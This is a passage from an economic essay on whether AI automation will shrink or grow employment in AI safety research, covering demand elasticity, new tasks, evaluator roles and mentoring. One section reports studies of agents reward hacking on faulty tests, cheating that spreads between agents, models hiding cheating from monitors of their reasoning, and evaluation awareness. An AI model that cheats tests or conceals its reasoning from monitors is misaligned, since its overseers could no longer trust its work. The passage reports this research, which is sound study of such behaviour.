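researcher-days = number of studies × human days per study

Suppose the sabotage study takes 100 researcher-days at $1,000 a day, or $100,000, not counting computing. With AI, it takes 40 researcher-days and $10,000 of AI, or $50,000 in total. The cost has halved, but human time per study has fallen by 60%, so the field needs 2.5 times as many studies to keep everyone employed.

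The price elasticity of demand is the percentage rise in the quantity demanded for each one percent fall in cost. If it stays the same over the whole range of costs, the break-even value is

ln(old human days ÷ new human days) ÷ ln(old cost ÷ new cost) = ln 2.5 ÷ ln 2 ≈ 1.3

The table starts from a small field with five researchers, who complete ten studies a year for $1 million.

| Price elasticity | Studies a year | Spending | Researchers |
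| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | $500,000 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 14 | $710,000 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 20 | $1,000,000 | 4.0 |
| 1.3 | 25 | $1,250,000 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 40 | $2,000,000 | 8.0 |

A fixed budget corresponds to an elasticity of exactly one. It buys twice as many studies but employs four researchers instead of five, and it would have to grow by 25% to employ all five again. AI saves 600 days of work on the original ten studies, and the fixed budget spends 400 of those days on additional studies, which energy economists would call a rebound of 67%. If the rebound were 20 to 40%, as is typical for energy, the field would employ only about three people.

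The break-even elasticity depends heavily on what the AI costs. *Quotes, data and comments* reproduces a passage in which Jevons himself warned against forgetting that a better engine costs more to buy and maintain. If the AI were free, an elasticity of 1 would be enough to keep all five researchers. If it cost $30,000 per study, the elasticity would have to be 2.6, and at $50,000 it would have to be 8.7, which is implausible. Costs that AI doesn't reduce also raise the break-even elasticity. With $20,000 of computing per study, both before and after AI is introduced, it is 1.7.

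The demand elasticity needed for employment to grow also rises as people's share of the budget shrinks. If AI saves a little more human time at no extra cost, the elasticity must exceed one divided by the labor share. That means above 1.25 at a labor share of 80%, but above 3.3 at 30%, because saving human time then does less to lower the cost of a study. The Jevons argument is therefore strongest early in automation, when people still account for most of the cost.

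### Who decides how much safety research to buy

Nobody seems to have measured the price elasticity of demand for safety research. It probably varies a lot among funders.

A foundation with a fixed budget for AI safety has an elasticity of one until it changes the budget. Suppose it can change the budget, and it ranks possible studies by value and funds every study worth at least what it costs. At $100,000 per study, the tenth study on its list is just worth funding. At $50,000, the foundation also funds studies further down the list, as long as they are worth at least half as much as the tenth. Employment doesn't fall if the 25th study meets that standard. I would be surprised if a good grantmaker couldn't find 25 such studies today, but it might be harder in a field that already publishes thousands.

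At an AI company, managers want some safety research because they can't release a model without it. Demand for that research depends on the release schedule rather than the cost of a study. If a company runs a fixed set of tests on each model, it spends less when tests get cheaper but doesn't run more of them, so the elasticity of demand is close to zero. Research that is more exploratory could expand, but the safety team has to compete for the money with every other use the company has for it.

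Legal duties also create demand that hardly responds to cost, at least at first. A law that requires a sabotage test before each release requires the same number of tests whether they cost $100,000 or $50,000 each. In the longer run, lawmakers may require more tests. Chang argues that when AI makes it cheaper to comply with rules, politics may lead to more rules that recreate the work. Regulators would presumably find it easier to require a thorough study of every model if each study cost less, but Chang's prediction is about regulation in general and isn't based on data about AI safety.

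Customers may respond most to price. A bank that lets AI agents edit its software might want to know how often a monitor misses sabotage in that software, and more banks would pay $50,000 to find out than $100,000. Chang describes a similar unmet need in law, where low-income Americans get inadequate help or none for 92% of their civil legal problems. But most customers would want a standard test run on their own systems. AI can already do most of this specified execution, so each extra study would need far fewer than 40 human days.

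### Cheaper research or riskier AI

Demand for safety research can also grow because there are more AI systems, or because they can do more damage. A developer that releases four models a year instead of two needs twice as many tests, whatever each test costs. This is not a Jevons effect, since it would happen even if research did not get cheaper.

The two are easy to confuse, because the same progress in AI makes research cheaper and raises the risks. Suppose AI halves the cost of a study, and the small field goes from 10 studies to 25 while still employing five people. Suppose also that funders alarmed by more powerful AI would have paid for 15 studies at the old cost. Cheaper research then accounts only for the rise from 15 to 25, which implies an elasticity of about 0.7, rather than the 1.3 implied by the full rise from 10. Without AI tools, the field would have employed 7.5 people, so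 automation eliminated a third of the jobs it would otherwise have had, even though employment held steady.

Researchers could separate the causes by comparing areas of safety research that address the same risks but differ in how much AI has cut their costs. If funding grew just as fast in the areas where costs fell less, lower costs would probably not be the reason for the growth.

Growth from other causes may affect employment more than the elasticity does. McAleese's growth rate of 21% a year for technical staff mostly reflects years before AI could do much of the research. At that rate, the field would make up the 20% loss under a fixed budget in about 14 months. If AI cut costs and human time by this much every year, the growth and the losses would nearly cancel out.

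### Evidence that people do more when work gets cheaper

In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers. On average, they estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have been done otherwise. Examples included data dashboards, documentation, extra tests and exploratory work that would not have been worth doing by hand. The company's alignment and safety staff used Claude to visualize their data.

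If 27% of this work was new, Claude-assisted output was 1.37 times what it would otherwise have been. That increase would keep people equally busy if AI cut human time per piece of work by 27%, but not if AI cut it by 60%, as in the sabotage study. The estimate of new work is rough because Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* offered answers in bands 20 percentage points wide, the lowest being 0 to 20%. Much of the new work was "nice-to-have", which suggests that the value of extra work to the company fell fairly quickly.

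Scientists outside AI companies also seem to have plenty left to do. In *AI in Science: Early Insights* (2026), Codreanu, Imas and colleagues surveyed more than 600 of them. The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, most of which they put back into research. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk.

A growing backlog shows that questions aren't running out, but not that anyone will pay to answer them. AI also makes hypotheses easy to generate, so some of the backlog may not be worth testing. Hall points out in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that the sample probably overrepresents frequent AI users, since the researchers recruited scientists through online panels. For many of these scientists the obstacle is physical experiments, which most safety research doesn't need.

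Evidence from software is more detailed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose technology chief had ordered a doubling of merged pull requests (proposed code changes) per engineer. Ten months later, the average active developer submitted 2.09 times as many pull requests as before the order. In the paper's preferred estimate, AI accounts for a factor of 1.46. Pull requests also got larger, so developers had not reached the target by splitting up their work.

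The company's total volume grew 3.1 times, which implies about 1.5 times as many active developers. Output per person and the number of active developers both rose, which is consistent with a Jevons effect. But the company may have been growing anyway, and managers who had written little code began to contribute more, so AI may not have caused any hiring. The extra output also came from a mandate rather than customer demand.

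A large increase in code can lead to a much smaller increase in finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, matched more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, with similar developers from a year earlier. Those who adopted all three generations of AI coding tools made 180% more commits (saved sets of changes), but worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases. The researchers estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human work that follows, which makes the two strong complements.

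They also looked at demand, using four app marketplaces. The number of new apps rose in most of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any, and a growing share of apps had almost no users. This is the best evidence here against a Jevons effect, although people may just be taking longer to discover new apps. The equivalent in safety research would be many more papers, with no change in how any developer trains or tests its models.

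### Bank tellers and windmills

Bank tellers are the standard example of workers who kept their jobs because the service they provided became cheaper and expanded. Chang, citing the economist James Bessen, reports that cash machines reduced the number of tellers per branch from about 20 in 1988 to 13 in 2004. Branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened 43% more of them in cities, and total teller employment grew.

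These figures don't quite meet the headcount condition. With 13 tellers per branch instead of 20, banks needed 54% more branches to employ as many tellers as before. An increase of 43% would have left them with 7% fewer tellers. Something else must have contributed to the growth, perhaps branches outside cities or, as Gans suggested, a general rise in demand for banking.

In *The Coal Question*, Jevons describes how better steam engines increased the use of coal and reduced the use of water wheels. As engines improved, they replaced water wheels in one mill after another and allowed the factory system to grow, and each additional engine burned more coal. Jevons reports that in 1856 steam engines supplied 137,711 horsepower to the United Kingdom's textile factories, almost six times as much as water power.

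The use of windmills declined. Owners kept running the windmills that ground corn until they burned down or wore out, but never rebuilt them, and the work moved to steam mills. Engineers had already brought windmills and water wheels close to their maximum efficiency, but Jevons expected the efficiency of steam engines to at least triple.

If every additional study requires some of a researcher's time, that time resembles coal, and demand for it can grow as research gets cheaper. But if AI can do the additional studies alone, researchers' time resembles wind, and growing demand for research won't prevent AI from replacing it.

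### Where the extra demand could stop

Funders may keep the savings, as in the table's first row, where three of the five researchers lose their jobs. Even funders who spend more may not employ more researchers. If the extra money raises researchers' pay by 25%, a $1.25 million budget funds 4.2 researchers instead of five.

Useful questions may also run out. *The Jevons Paradox for Intelligence*, an essay in the magazine Arachne, quotes a critic who thinks that demand for services such as legal document review and tax preparation is limited, so higher productivity leads fairly directly to job cuts. The essay disagrees and expects firms to use AI to develop new products. Demand for some safety work does look limited, such as running a standard set of tests on each new model. In other safety work, as Africa argues, the main shortage is of precise questions. People still have to formulate most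 of these, so the shortage raises demand for some researchers and limits it for others.

Reviewers may reach their limit before funders do. Suppose the people able to judge sabotage studies can review only 15 a year, and funders won't pay for studies that nobody has checked. The field then stops growing at 15 studies a year and three researchers, however much cheaper the studies get. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls validating AI-generated ideas the biggest question for science funders, and adds that peer review needs help to keep functioning.

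The software company that He and colleagues studied hit this limit. The number of reviewers grew 1.5 times while pull requests grew 3.1 times. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that AI reviewed rose from 19% to about 84%.

Automation took over much of the reviewing, but the volume had grown so much that people still reviewed about 2.4 times as many pull requests as before and commented on about 1.7 times as many. Their reviews also became shallower. He and colleagues found no rise in the share of changes that developers later reversed. But a flawed threat model doesn't crash a program the way faulty code can, so safety researchers would be less likely to notice that their reviews had become too lenient.

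Finally, AI could meet the extra demand alone. A reader of the Arachne essay argued that new uses for intelligence create work for people only if there is a limit to how far AI can replace them. Some companies have already removed people from part of the process. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that the software company StrongDM tells its AI agents that humans must not review code.

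Scientists still often follow up on AI output. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analyzed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists and found that the scientists asked ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise its output after about a third of their requests. For the same kind of task, they did so more often when the request required more expertise.

Suppose people in the small field still spend 40 days on each of the original ten studies, but AI does the other 15 with five days of human checking each. The field then completes 25 studies a year with 2.4 researchers instead of five. It would need to complete 130 studies a year to employ all five, 13 times as many as it started with.

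## Does more capable AI create new work for safety researchers?

The small field in the last example needed 13 times as many studies to keep everyone employed, because AI did most of the work on each additional study. New tasks could keep people employed with a smaller increase in output. For example, if every sabotage study also had to check whether the model had detected that it was being tested, and only a person could do that check, each study would take more human time.

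### When a new task helps workers

Acemoglu and Restrepo named the reinstatement effect, the rise in demand for people when new tasks appear that people do better than machines. In the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, new tasks change a group's wage by

% change in wage = (1/λ) × (% change in output − % change in the total number of tasks + % growth in the group's tasks)

where λ is again the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If a group's tasks grow by 4%, output and the total number of tasks each grow by 1%, and λ is 0.5, the group's wage rises by 8%.

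New tasks create work for people only if people have a comparative advantage in them, meaning that people perform better relative to AI in these tasks than in other work. Acemoglu and colleagues ensure this by assuming that employers prefer people for the new tasks at current wages. In a footnote, they mention new tasks that go to machines instead, such as cutting a newly designed part with a computer-controlled tool. They leave such tasks out because these have mattered less for wages so far, but AI could make them matter much more.

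The lab in the table again has a $2.4 million budget, and AI does each day's worth of implementation work for $50. Every study now includes a new task.

| New task in each study | Human days per study | Cost per study | Studies a year | Researchers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 60 | $82,000 | 29.3 | 8.8 |
| 10 days' work, done by a person | 70 | $92,000 | 26.1 | 9.1 |
| 10 days' work, done by AI at $50 a day | 60 | $82,500 | 29.1 | 8.7 |
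| 50 days' work, done by a person | 110 | $132,000 | 18.2 | 10.0 |

On a fixed budget, the new task mostly takes money from the old tasks. The lab would return to ten researchers only if the new task required 50 human days, and they would then finish fewer studies than before AI. If the funder instead paid for the ten-day task on top of all 29.3 studies, the budget would rise by 12% and the lab would employ 10.2 people. If AI does the new task, employment falls slightly.

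When people do get the new tasks, the gains look large. In US data from 1980 to 2016, Acemoglu and colleagues found that 10% more new tasks for a group of workers was associated with an 8.5% rise in its relative wage and a 26% rise in hours worked. The rise in hours is about three times the fall in hours they found when a group lost 10% of its tasks to automation. Like their results on automation, these figures only compare groups with one another.

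### How much new work has appeared in the past

The US Census Bureau keeps an index of job titles and adds new ones as more people report them. It added "artificial intelligence specialist" in 2000 and "cybersecurity analyst" in 2018. *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2026) matched these titles to the job descriptions that workers wrote on census and survey forms. It found that 18.3% of workers in 2011–2023 had jobs introduced since 1970. In 1950, 7.2% of workers had jobs introduced since 1930.

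Earlier estimates were higher. Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) concluded in *New Frontiers* that most current employment is in specialties introduced since 1940. At the time, researchers had to infer employment in new specialties from the share of new titles in each occupation. For jobs introduced since 1970, that method gives about one worker in three, while the direct count gives fewer than one in five.

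Workers in new jobs earned about 17% more than others in the recent data, mainly because new titles are more common in well-paid occupations. A smaller premium remains among similar workers in the same occupation. According to the Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?* (2026), this premium is four times larger for jobs linked to new technology, and it shrinks as more people learn the necessary skills.

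This history is encouraging, but it isn't enough to predict what will happen with AI. The index includes a job title only if people do the work, so the data omit any new task that machines did from the start. New work also accumulated slowly, at less than 4% of employment per decade in both periods. And the balance between new work and automation may be getting worse. *New Frontiers* found that automation has reduced demand for labor more strongly over the last four decades, while the boost from technologies that complement workers has not grown.

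New jobs can also disappear. The telephone created work for switchboard operators, but between 1920 and 1940 AT&T installed mechanical switching in one US city after another. Autor and colleagues cite research showing that a city's operator employment fell by 50 to 80% within a decade of the change.

### New tasks in safety research

More capable AI has created several tasks that barely existed a few years ago. These do not include running an existing test on more models, which is only more of an old task.

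One new kind of work is studying how behavior spreads among many agents. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by cheating, which their instructions forbade. Working alone, 7% of agents cheated. When a shared record showed a teammate's cheat labeled as accepted, 94% did, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Even when an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record, nearly always labeled as rejected, also cheated.

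Vaid concludes that testers who examine agents one at a time will miss this problem, so evaluations should let agents see each other's graded work. The size of the problem varies by model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming tasks, so researchers now have to find out whether other violations spread in other kinds of work.

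Another new task is studying how training changes a model's written reasoning. Developers read this reasoning to catch bad behavior, but training can make it less informative. Vaid cites a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues, who rewarded a model when a monitor saw no cheating in its reasoning. Under strong training pressure, the model kept cheating but stopped writing that it intended to. Vaid also cites a 2026 study by Mitrani Hadida and colleagues, which found that models can learn to hide cheating even when training penalizes only their final actions, and that the hidden cheating carries over to new tasks.

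Researchers also have to test whether a model detects that they are evaluating it, since it might behave well only during tests. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6, a released model, would sabotage people's work. According to PulseAugur, a news aggregator, one of METR's main concerns was that the model's awareness of being evaluated could have weakened the report's evidence on alignment.

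Writing and reviewing such risk reports is new work. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) dates from October 2025, when Anthropic still called its report a pilot. By May, METR (2026) was reviewing a later report's discussion of AI's contribution to AI research, and found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR considered weak evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

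Six months later, METR took on the fifth new task by publishing its own assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, according to METR, and researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to combine it. So far, AI is bad at the kind of judgment needed to combine such evidence.

But much of the work within these new tasks is familiar. Once a researcher has designed a test of whether cheating spreads, running it on the next model means following a set procedure, which AI can often do. Vaid's study used 20,111 agents and has a single author.

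### Are people being hired to do it?

The best evidence of new jobs is the "embedded evaluator", an outsider who works inside an AI company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team this access. The team has six people, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They already worked for METR, so this is evidence of a new role more than of new hiring.

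The planned budgets are much larger. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity. Together that is at least $400 million a year. If all $400 million went to pay, at $200,000 per person, it would employ 2,000 people, roughly as many as now work in the whole field. If 30% went to pay, it would employ 600.

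Even 600 may be too many, because the two companies' figures could overlap if Anthropic pays Accenture for its work, and Accenture could move existing staff into these roles. Still, the sum would matter even if only a quarter of it were new spending on evaluation. Comparable figures, including headcounts, don't seem to exist for the other new tasks, such as studying groups of agents or how training changes written reasoning.

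### Work that laws could create

In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed that embedded evaluators check whether companies keep their safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how companies train their models as well as the finished products. The precedent is banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law with five parts:

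- required risk assessments
- testing and auditing
- embedded evaluators
- speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement
- measures to pace the most advanced AI development

Each part would create tasks. A speed limit, for instance, requires someone to measure the speed, as METR tried to do. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei had already called in June for mandatory testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research.

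A law that requires a test doesn't necessarily create work for people, since AI could run the test. Requiring resident evaluators creates jobs directly, but perhaps not many. Six evaluators at each of five developers would be 30 people. Ten times as many would be 300, a substantial addition to a field of about 2,000.

The law might need teams of that size to achieve its aim. SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff to check Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. A government evaluator would have more authority, but it would have to hire staff. OpenAI has proposed making the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation the government's main institution for evaluating the most advanced models and measuring AI's self-improvement. McAleese counted ten people at the center in 2025. The Institute for Security and Technology's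 *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes OpenAI's proposal for listing obligations without the steps that have to come first.

Public policy has created new work before. Autor and colleagues compared US counties where the government commissioned large factories during the Second World War with similar counties without them. There was no difference in the share of workers in new jobs in 1940, but by 1950 the share was 0.35 percentage points higher in the counties with the factories. This was a modest gain, about 5% of the national share of 7.2%.

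### Creation against automation

Whether new tasks can keep people employed depends on how quickly they appear and how long people keep them. Suppose c new tasks appear each year and people keep a task for T years on average before AI takes it over. If people now do H tasks, then

yearly change in human tasks = c − H ÷ T

The number of human tasks settles at c × T, where the two terms are equal. For simplicity, the calculation assumes that every task takes the same amount of human work and is equally likely to pass to AI in any given year. The table starts with 100 human tasks and adds 20 a year.

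| Average time before AI takes over a task | Human tasks after 1 year | After 3 years | In the long run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 years | 76 | 53 | 40 |
| 5 years | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 years | 110 | 126 | 200 |

With the same supply of new tasks, human work doubles in one case and falls by 60% in another. If faster AI progress doubles the rate at which new tasks appear but halves the time people keep each one, the long-run number of human tasks stays the same, but people have to change tasks twice as often. Someone who needs six months to learn a task spends 5% of the task's life learning it if it lasts ten years, but half if it lasts one year.

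Nobody seems to have measured either number for safety research, but time horizons allow a rough guess at T. The latest estimate is that they double every 3.6 months. If a new task is out of reach only because it requires a horizon 16 times as long as today's, AI needs four doublings, or about 14 months. If it requires a horizon 1,000 times as long, that takes ten doublings, or three years. To keep 100 tasks for humans, the field would then have to create 83 new ones a year in the first case and 33 in the second.

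That looks hard to sustain. But time horizons are measured mostly on tasks with clear answers, so they are weak evidence about tasks that people can't easily score. Designing a good test or judging ambiguous evidence could remain human work for much longer than three years, or AI could learn to do it sooner than the trend implies. One warning comes from Anthropic's alignment experiments, where starting points from people helped the agents much less in the second study than in the first.

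### Could AI take the new tasks from the start?

In this model, a task that AI does from the beginning counts as zero years of human work. If half of all new tasks go straight to AI and people keep the other half for four years, the average is two years, and human work shrinks as in the first row. Autor and colleagues acknowledge a more extreme possibility, which the economist Daniel Susskind calls "task encroachment", in which machines take over more and more tasks until labor's share of income falls to zero. They think new work, which this account leaves out, has prevented that outcome. But new work had this effect because people had, or could acquire, the scarce expertise it required. A sufficiently capable AI could acquire that expertise first and immediately copy it to every other instance.

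People usually reply that some tasks need a person however capable AI becomes, because the evaluator has to be independent or someone has to be accountable. Independence is a good reason not to let a company's model judge its own safety, but a weaker reason to use people, since an evaluator could use another developer's model. Anthropic's criteria for independence are that evaluators hold no equity in the company and don't depend on it financially or operationally, and people can fail such tests too. SE Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it decides which material falls into the categories it may redact.

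Another developer's model might still share the blind spots of the system under review, while a person is less likely to share them. This argument for human reviewers holds only while there is no good evidence that AI evaluators are trustworthy.

Accountability requirements may create only limited work for human safety researchers. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as arguing that AI companies should be liable for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with AI legislation. Such liability would give companies a reason to pay for careful assessments. But if AI assessments became more reliable than human ones, reasonable care might require companies to use AI. A regulator could still require a person to sign the report, and a conscientious person would want to understand it first, but one person can be accountable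 for the work of many AI agents.

Tasks that stay human for these reasons add a fixed number to the stock of human work. In the first row of the table, that stock falls from 100 tasks to 40. If 30 of the original tasks always remain human, it falls only to 70. The field would have to reserve 60 tasks for humans to avoid any decline.

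## Which researchers gain and which lose?

Total demand for human research can hold steady while the mix of jobs changes. Suppose that in the sabotage study, a senior researcher spends 30 days choosing the question, designing the study and doing half of the interpreting and checking, and junior researchers do the other 70 days of work. A lab that completes 20 such studies a year employs three seniors and seven juniors. If AI takes over implementation, running and writing, each study still takes 30 senior days but only 10 junior days. If the lab can then fund 50 studies a year, it still employs the equivalent of ten full-time researchers, but 7.5 are senior and 2.5 are junior.

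The lab also has to find the extra seniors. With only the original three, it can complete at most 20 studies, however much money it has, and it needs only one junior for the remaining junior work, so employment falls from ten to four.

### Easy tasks and expert tasks

Autor and Thompson (2025) argue in *Expertise* that how automation affects a job depends on whether machines take over its easy tasks or its expert ones. They compare two kinds of US clerk who both lost much of their routine work to computers.

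| | Jobs, 1980 | Jobs, 2018 | Real hourly wage, 1980 | Real hourly wage, 2018 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

For accounting clerks, the routine work that was automated was mostly the easy part of the job, such as basic bookkeeping. The remaining problem-solving requires training, so fewer people qualified and pay rose. For inventory clerks, the routine work was the most expert part. Almost anyone can do the remaining counting, stocking and weighing, so employment grew and pay fell.

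In Autor and Thompson's model, people can do every task at or below their level of expertise and none above it. Each worker must also do all of a job's tasks that machines don't do. When machines take over the hardest task, less expert people can enter the job. Under these assumptions, automating the easy tasks disqualifies nobody, because everyone in the job can already do the hardest one. But research teams divide the work, and juniors often do only the easier tasks, so they can lose their place on the team when AI takes those over.

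The pattern holds more widely. Autor and Thompson measured the expertise of tasks in 303 occupations by how rare and specialized the words in the task descriptions were. When an occupation's average expertise rose by a tenth of a standard deviation, its wages rose by about 1.8% and its employment fell by about 5%, relative to other occupations. Losing tasks had a separate effect, as in the task-based model. A 10% drop in tasks went with about 14% fewer jobs. But changes in expertise explained only a few percent of the differences in wage growth, so they are a weak guide to any single job.

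Autor and Thompson also assume that the price elasticity of demand for each occupation's output is above one, which a safety lab on a fixed grant can't count on. If such a lab pays its senior researchers more, it has to cut spending elsewhere, most likely on junior posts.

### Research jobs one by one

The table applies this reasoning to research jobs, given what AI can do now. The last column is a judgment, not a measurement.

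| Role | Work that AI takes over | Work that remains | Likely effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Engineers who implement other people's designs | Writing and debugging experiment code | Giving instructions, running standard checks | Easier entry, lower pay |
| Engineers who work on production systems | Routine coding | Fitting safety changes into a large, complicated system | Fewer people qualify, higher pay |
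| Junior researchers | Experiments that someone else has specified | Judging results, deciding what to try next | Fewer posts, with higher requirements |
| Senior researchers | Coding, drafting, literature searches | Choosing questions, designing studies, deciding what to believe | Higher pay and more demand |
| Research managers | Scheduling, tracking, reporting | Developing people, setting priorities | More demand, unless teams shrink |
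| Theorists | Calculations, many proofs | Choosing definitions and assumptions | Depends on which part they are good at |

Research engineers appear twice because coding is the expert part of one job and the routine part of the other. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations achieved a verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else. If a senior researcher who codes badly can now get an experiment built almost as reliably as an engineer can, the ability to code no longer protects the engineer's pay, though knowing how a company's production system works still might.

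Theorists could also gain or lose. Proving a stated theorem takes years of training, but people and computers can check a proof, which makes the task well suited to AI. A theorist whose main strength is proving things may resemble the inventory clerk, while one who can tell whether a formal definition of deception captures the behavior people worry about looks more like the accounting clerk.

The prediction for research managers is the least certain. Autor and Thompson's measure of expertise failed only for management occupations, where higher scores went with slightly lower pay. They blame vague task descriptions such as "prepare plans". A lab with fewer junior researchers also has fewer people to manage.

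Labs may redesign these jobs. In Gans's example, a hospital where AI reads the images could give its radiologists a broad role that combines consulting with physicians and overseeing the AI, or it could hire a specialist for each task. A safety lab could similarly merge the engineer and researcher jobs, or create a separate job for checking AI's work. A merged job suits people with several skills, but someone with a single strong skill can stay if the jobs are separate.

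### Too few people to supervise

MATS Research, a nonprofit that runs a fellowship for new safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. It chose organizations from different parts of the field, including AI companies, nonprofits, think tanks and government bodies. John Teichman conducted all the interviews and wrote up his impressions without counting how many people gave each answer. Few of the interviews concerned governance, so the findings apply mainly to technical work.

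The main finding was that organizations have too few senior people who can supervise others. Even with money available, an organization can take on only as many juniors as its senior researchers can mentor well. It therefore hires people who need almost no supervision and relies heavily on recommendations from people who have worked with the candidate. Fellowships help by letting mentors observe people for months, although some organizations found three months too short to tell independent researchers from those who do well only under close supervision.

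AI seems to be making the position of junior researchers worse. According to the interviewees, experienced engineers notice and correct code that AI has designed badly, while junior engineers often accept code that someone later has to rewrite. Organizations still mostly wanted people who could quickly run experiments within an existing research agenda, but they expected demand for junior technical work to fall within two to five years. Most of the technical organizations also expected people who can create new research agendas to become more valuable within two years.

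These are forecasts by a small group, and MATS has an interest in concluding that the field needs better training programs. Nobody has systematically checked the predictions in its similar 2024 report. But managers in other industries expect something similar. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (Rost and Stephany, 2026) asked managers at 1,435 German firms to imagine needing more capacity for entry-level work. Managers told that the work required judgment and context were 0.54 points less willing, on a five-point scale, to use AI instead of hiring someone than managers told that it was standardized.

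The same managers expected AI to reduce their hiring of juniors over the next two years and, to a lesser extent, their hiring of experienced workers. Rost and Stephany had predicted that hiring of experienced workers would increase. Senior people may therefore be better placed than juniors without finding more jobs.

Many more people are trying to enter safety research. By one estimate from spring 2026, 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in the field this year, about as many as work in it now. At 21% annual growth, McAleese's rate for technical staff, a field of 2,000 would add about 420 jobs a year, or roughly one for every five fellows. Fellows' real odds should be somewhat better, because people leaving the field open up jobs and some fellows complete more than one program.

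Past fellows did much better than that. Constellation reports that over 80% of the first cohort of its Astra fellowship now work full-time in AI safety. But the field would have to nearly double for 80% of this year's fellows to do the same, so the figure for a small, carefully chosen early cohort is a poor guide for someone starting now.

Supervision is a problem even during the fellowships. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives about 120 fellows and 100 mentors per cohort. If every program ran three cohorts a year at that ratio, the field would need roughly 550 to 700 mentors at a time, about as many people as McAleese counted in all technical safety work in 2025. Other programs presumably have fewer mentors per fellow, or less experienced ones.

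### Where the next senior researchers come from

Juniors learn partly by doing the tasks that AI is now taking over. If all juniors eventually become senior, then

long-run number of seniors = number of juniors ÷ (years of training × share of seniors who leave each year)

With 50 juniors, five years of training and 10% of seniors leaving each year, a field keeps 100 seniors. Suppose it then halves its hiring of juniors. For five years nothing seems wrong, because the juniors already in training continue to replace the seniors who leave. After ten years the field has about 80 seniors, and eventually it has 50. (If AI learns to do senior researchers' work in the meantime, the shortage may not matter.)

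Each lab has a reason to hire fewer juniors. It saves on salaries immediately, while the whole field bears the later shortage of experienced researchers, and any junior it trains may leave for another employer.

Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, shows that training can suffer even if the number of junior jobs stays the same. In the model, novices work alongside an expert and pick up practical skills that nobody can fully write down. Suppose the best mentor in a field works with four juniors, and AI takes over half of the juniors' tasks. Two of the juniors move to weaker mentors, who can now start their own projects. Output rises at first, but fewer people learn from the best mentor, and the juniors who learned less go on to teach the next generation.

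Novices would pay to stay with the best mentor, but they have no savings and can't borrow against skills they don't yet have. They can offer only their work, which AI has made less valuable. Safety fellowships partly solve this because donors pay instead. MATS Research's *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* offers fellows $5,000 a month plus $8,000 a month for computing. This makes a fellow nearly free for the mentor, but it doesn't give the mentor more time.

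In Ide's model, AI can also let more juniors learn from the best mentors. If it reduces supervision enough for the best mentor to run three projects with two juniors each, six people learn from that mentor instead of four. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits a loss of training better than this gain, perhaps because experts can pay attention to only so many people. The MATS interviews support that explanation.

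Interviews in South Korea suggest how the loss happens. For *Who Will Become the Next Senior?*, Yu and Moon (2026) interviewed six senior software engineers and eight students or recent graduates. They concluded that seniors now use AI to do the entry-level work that juniors used to get, so juniors miss the struggle through which engineers used to learn. Students were also losing that practice at university, where using AI had become the norm. Yu and Moon found the participants through their own networks, so the study can't show how common the problem is.

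### Do novices with AI learn less?

The opposing view is that AI lets novices do useful work sooner, so they need less training. In the formula, halving the number of juniors does no harm if AI also halves the time they take to become senior.

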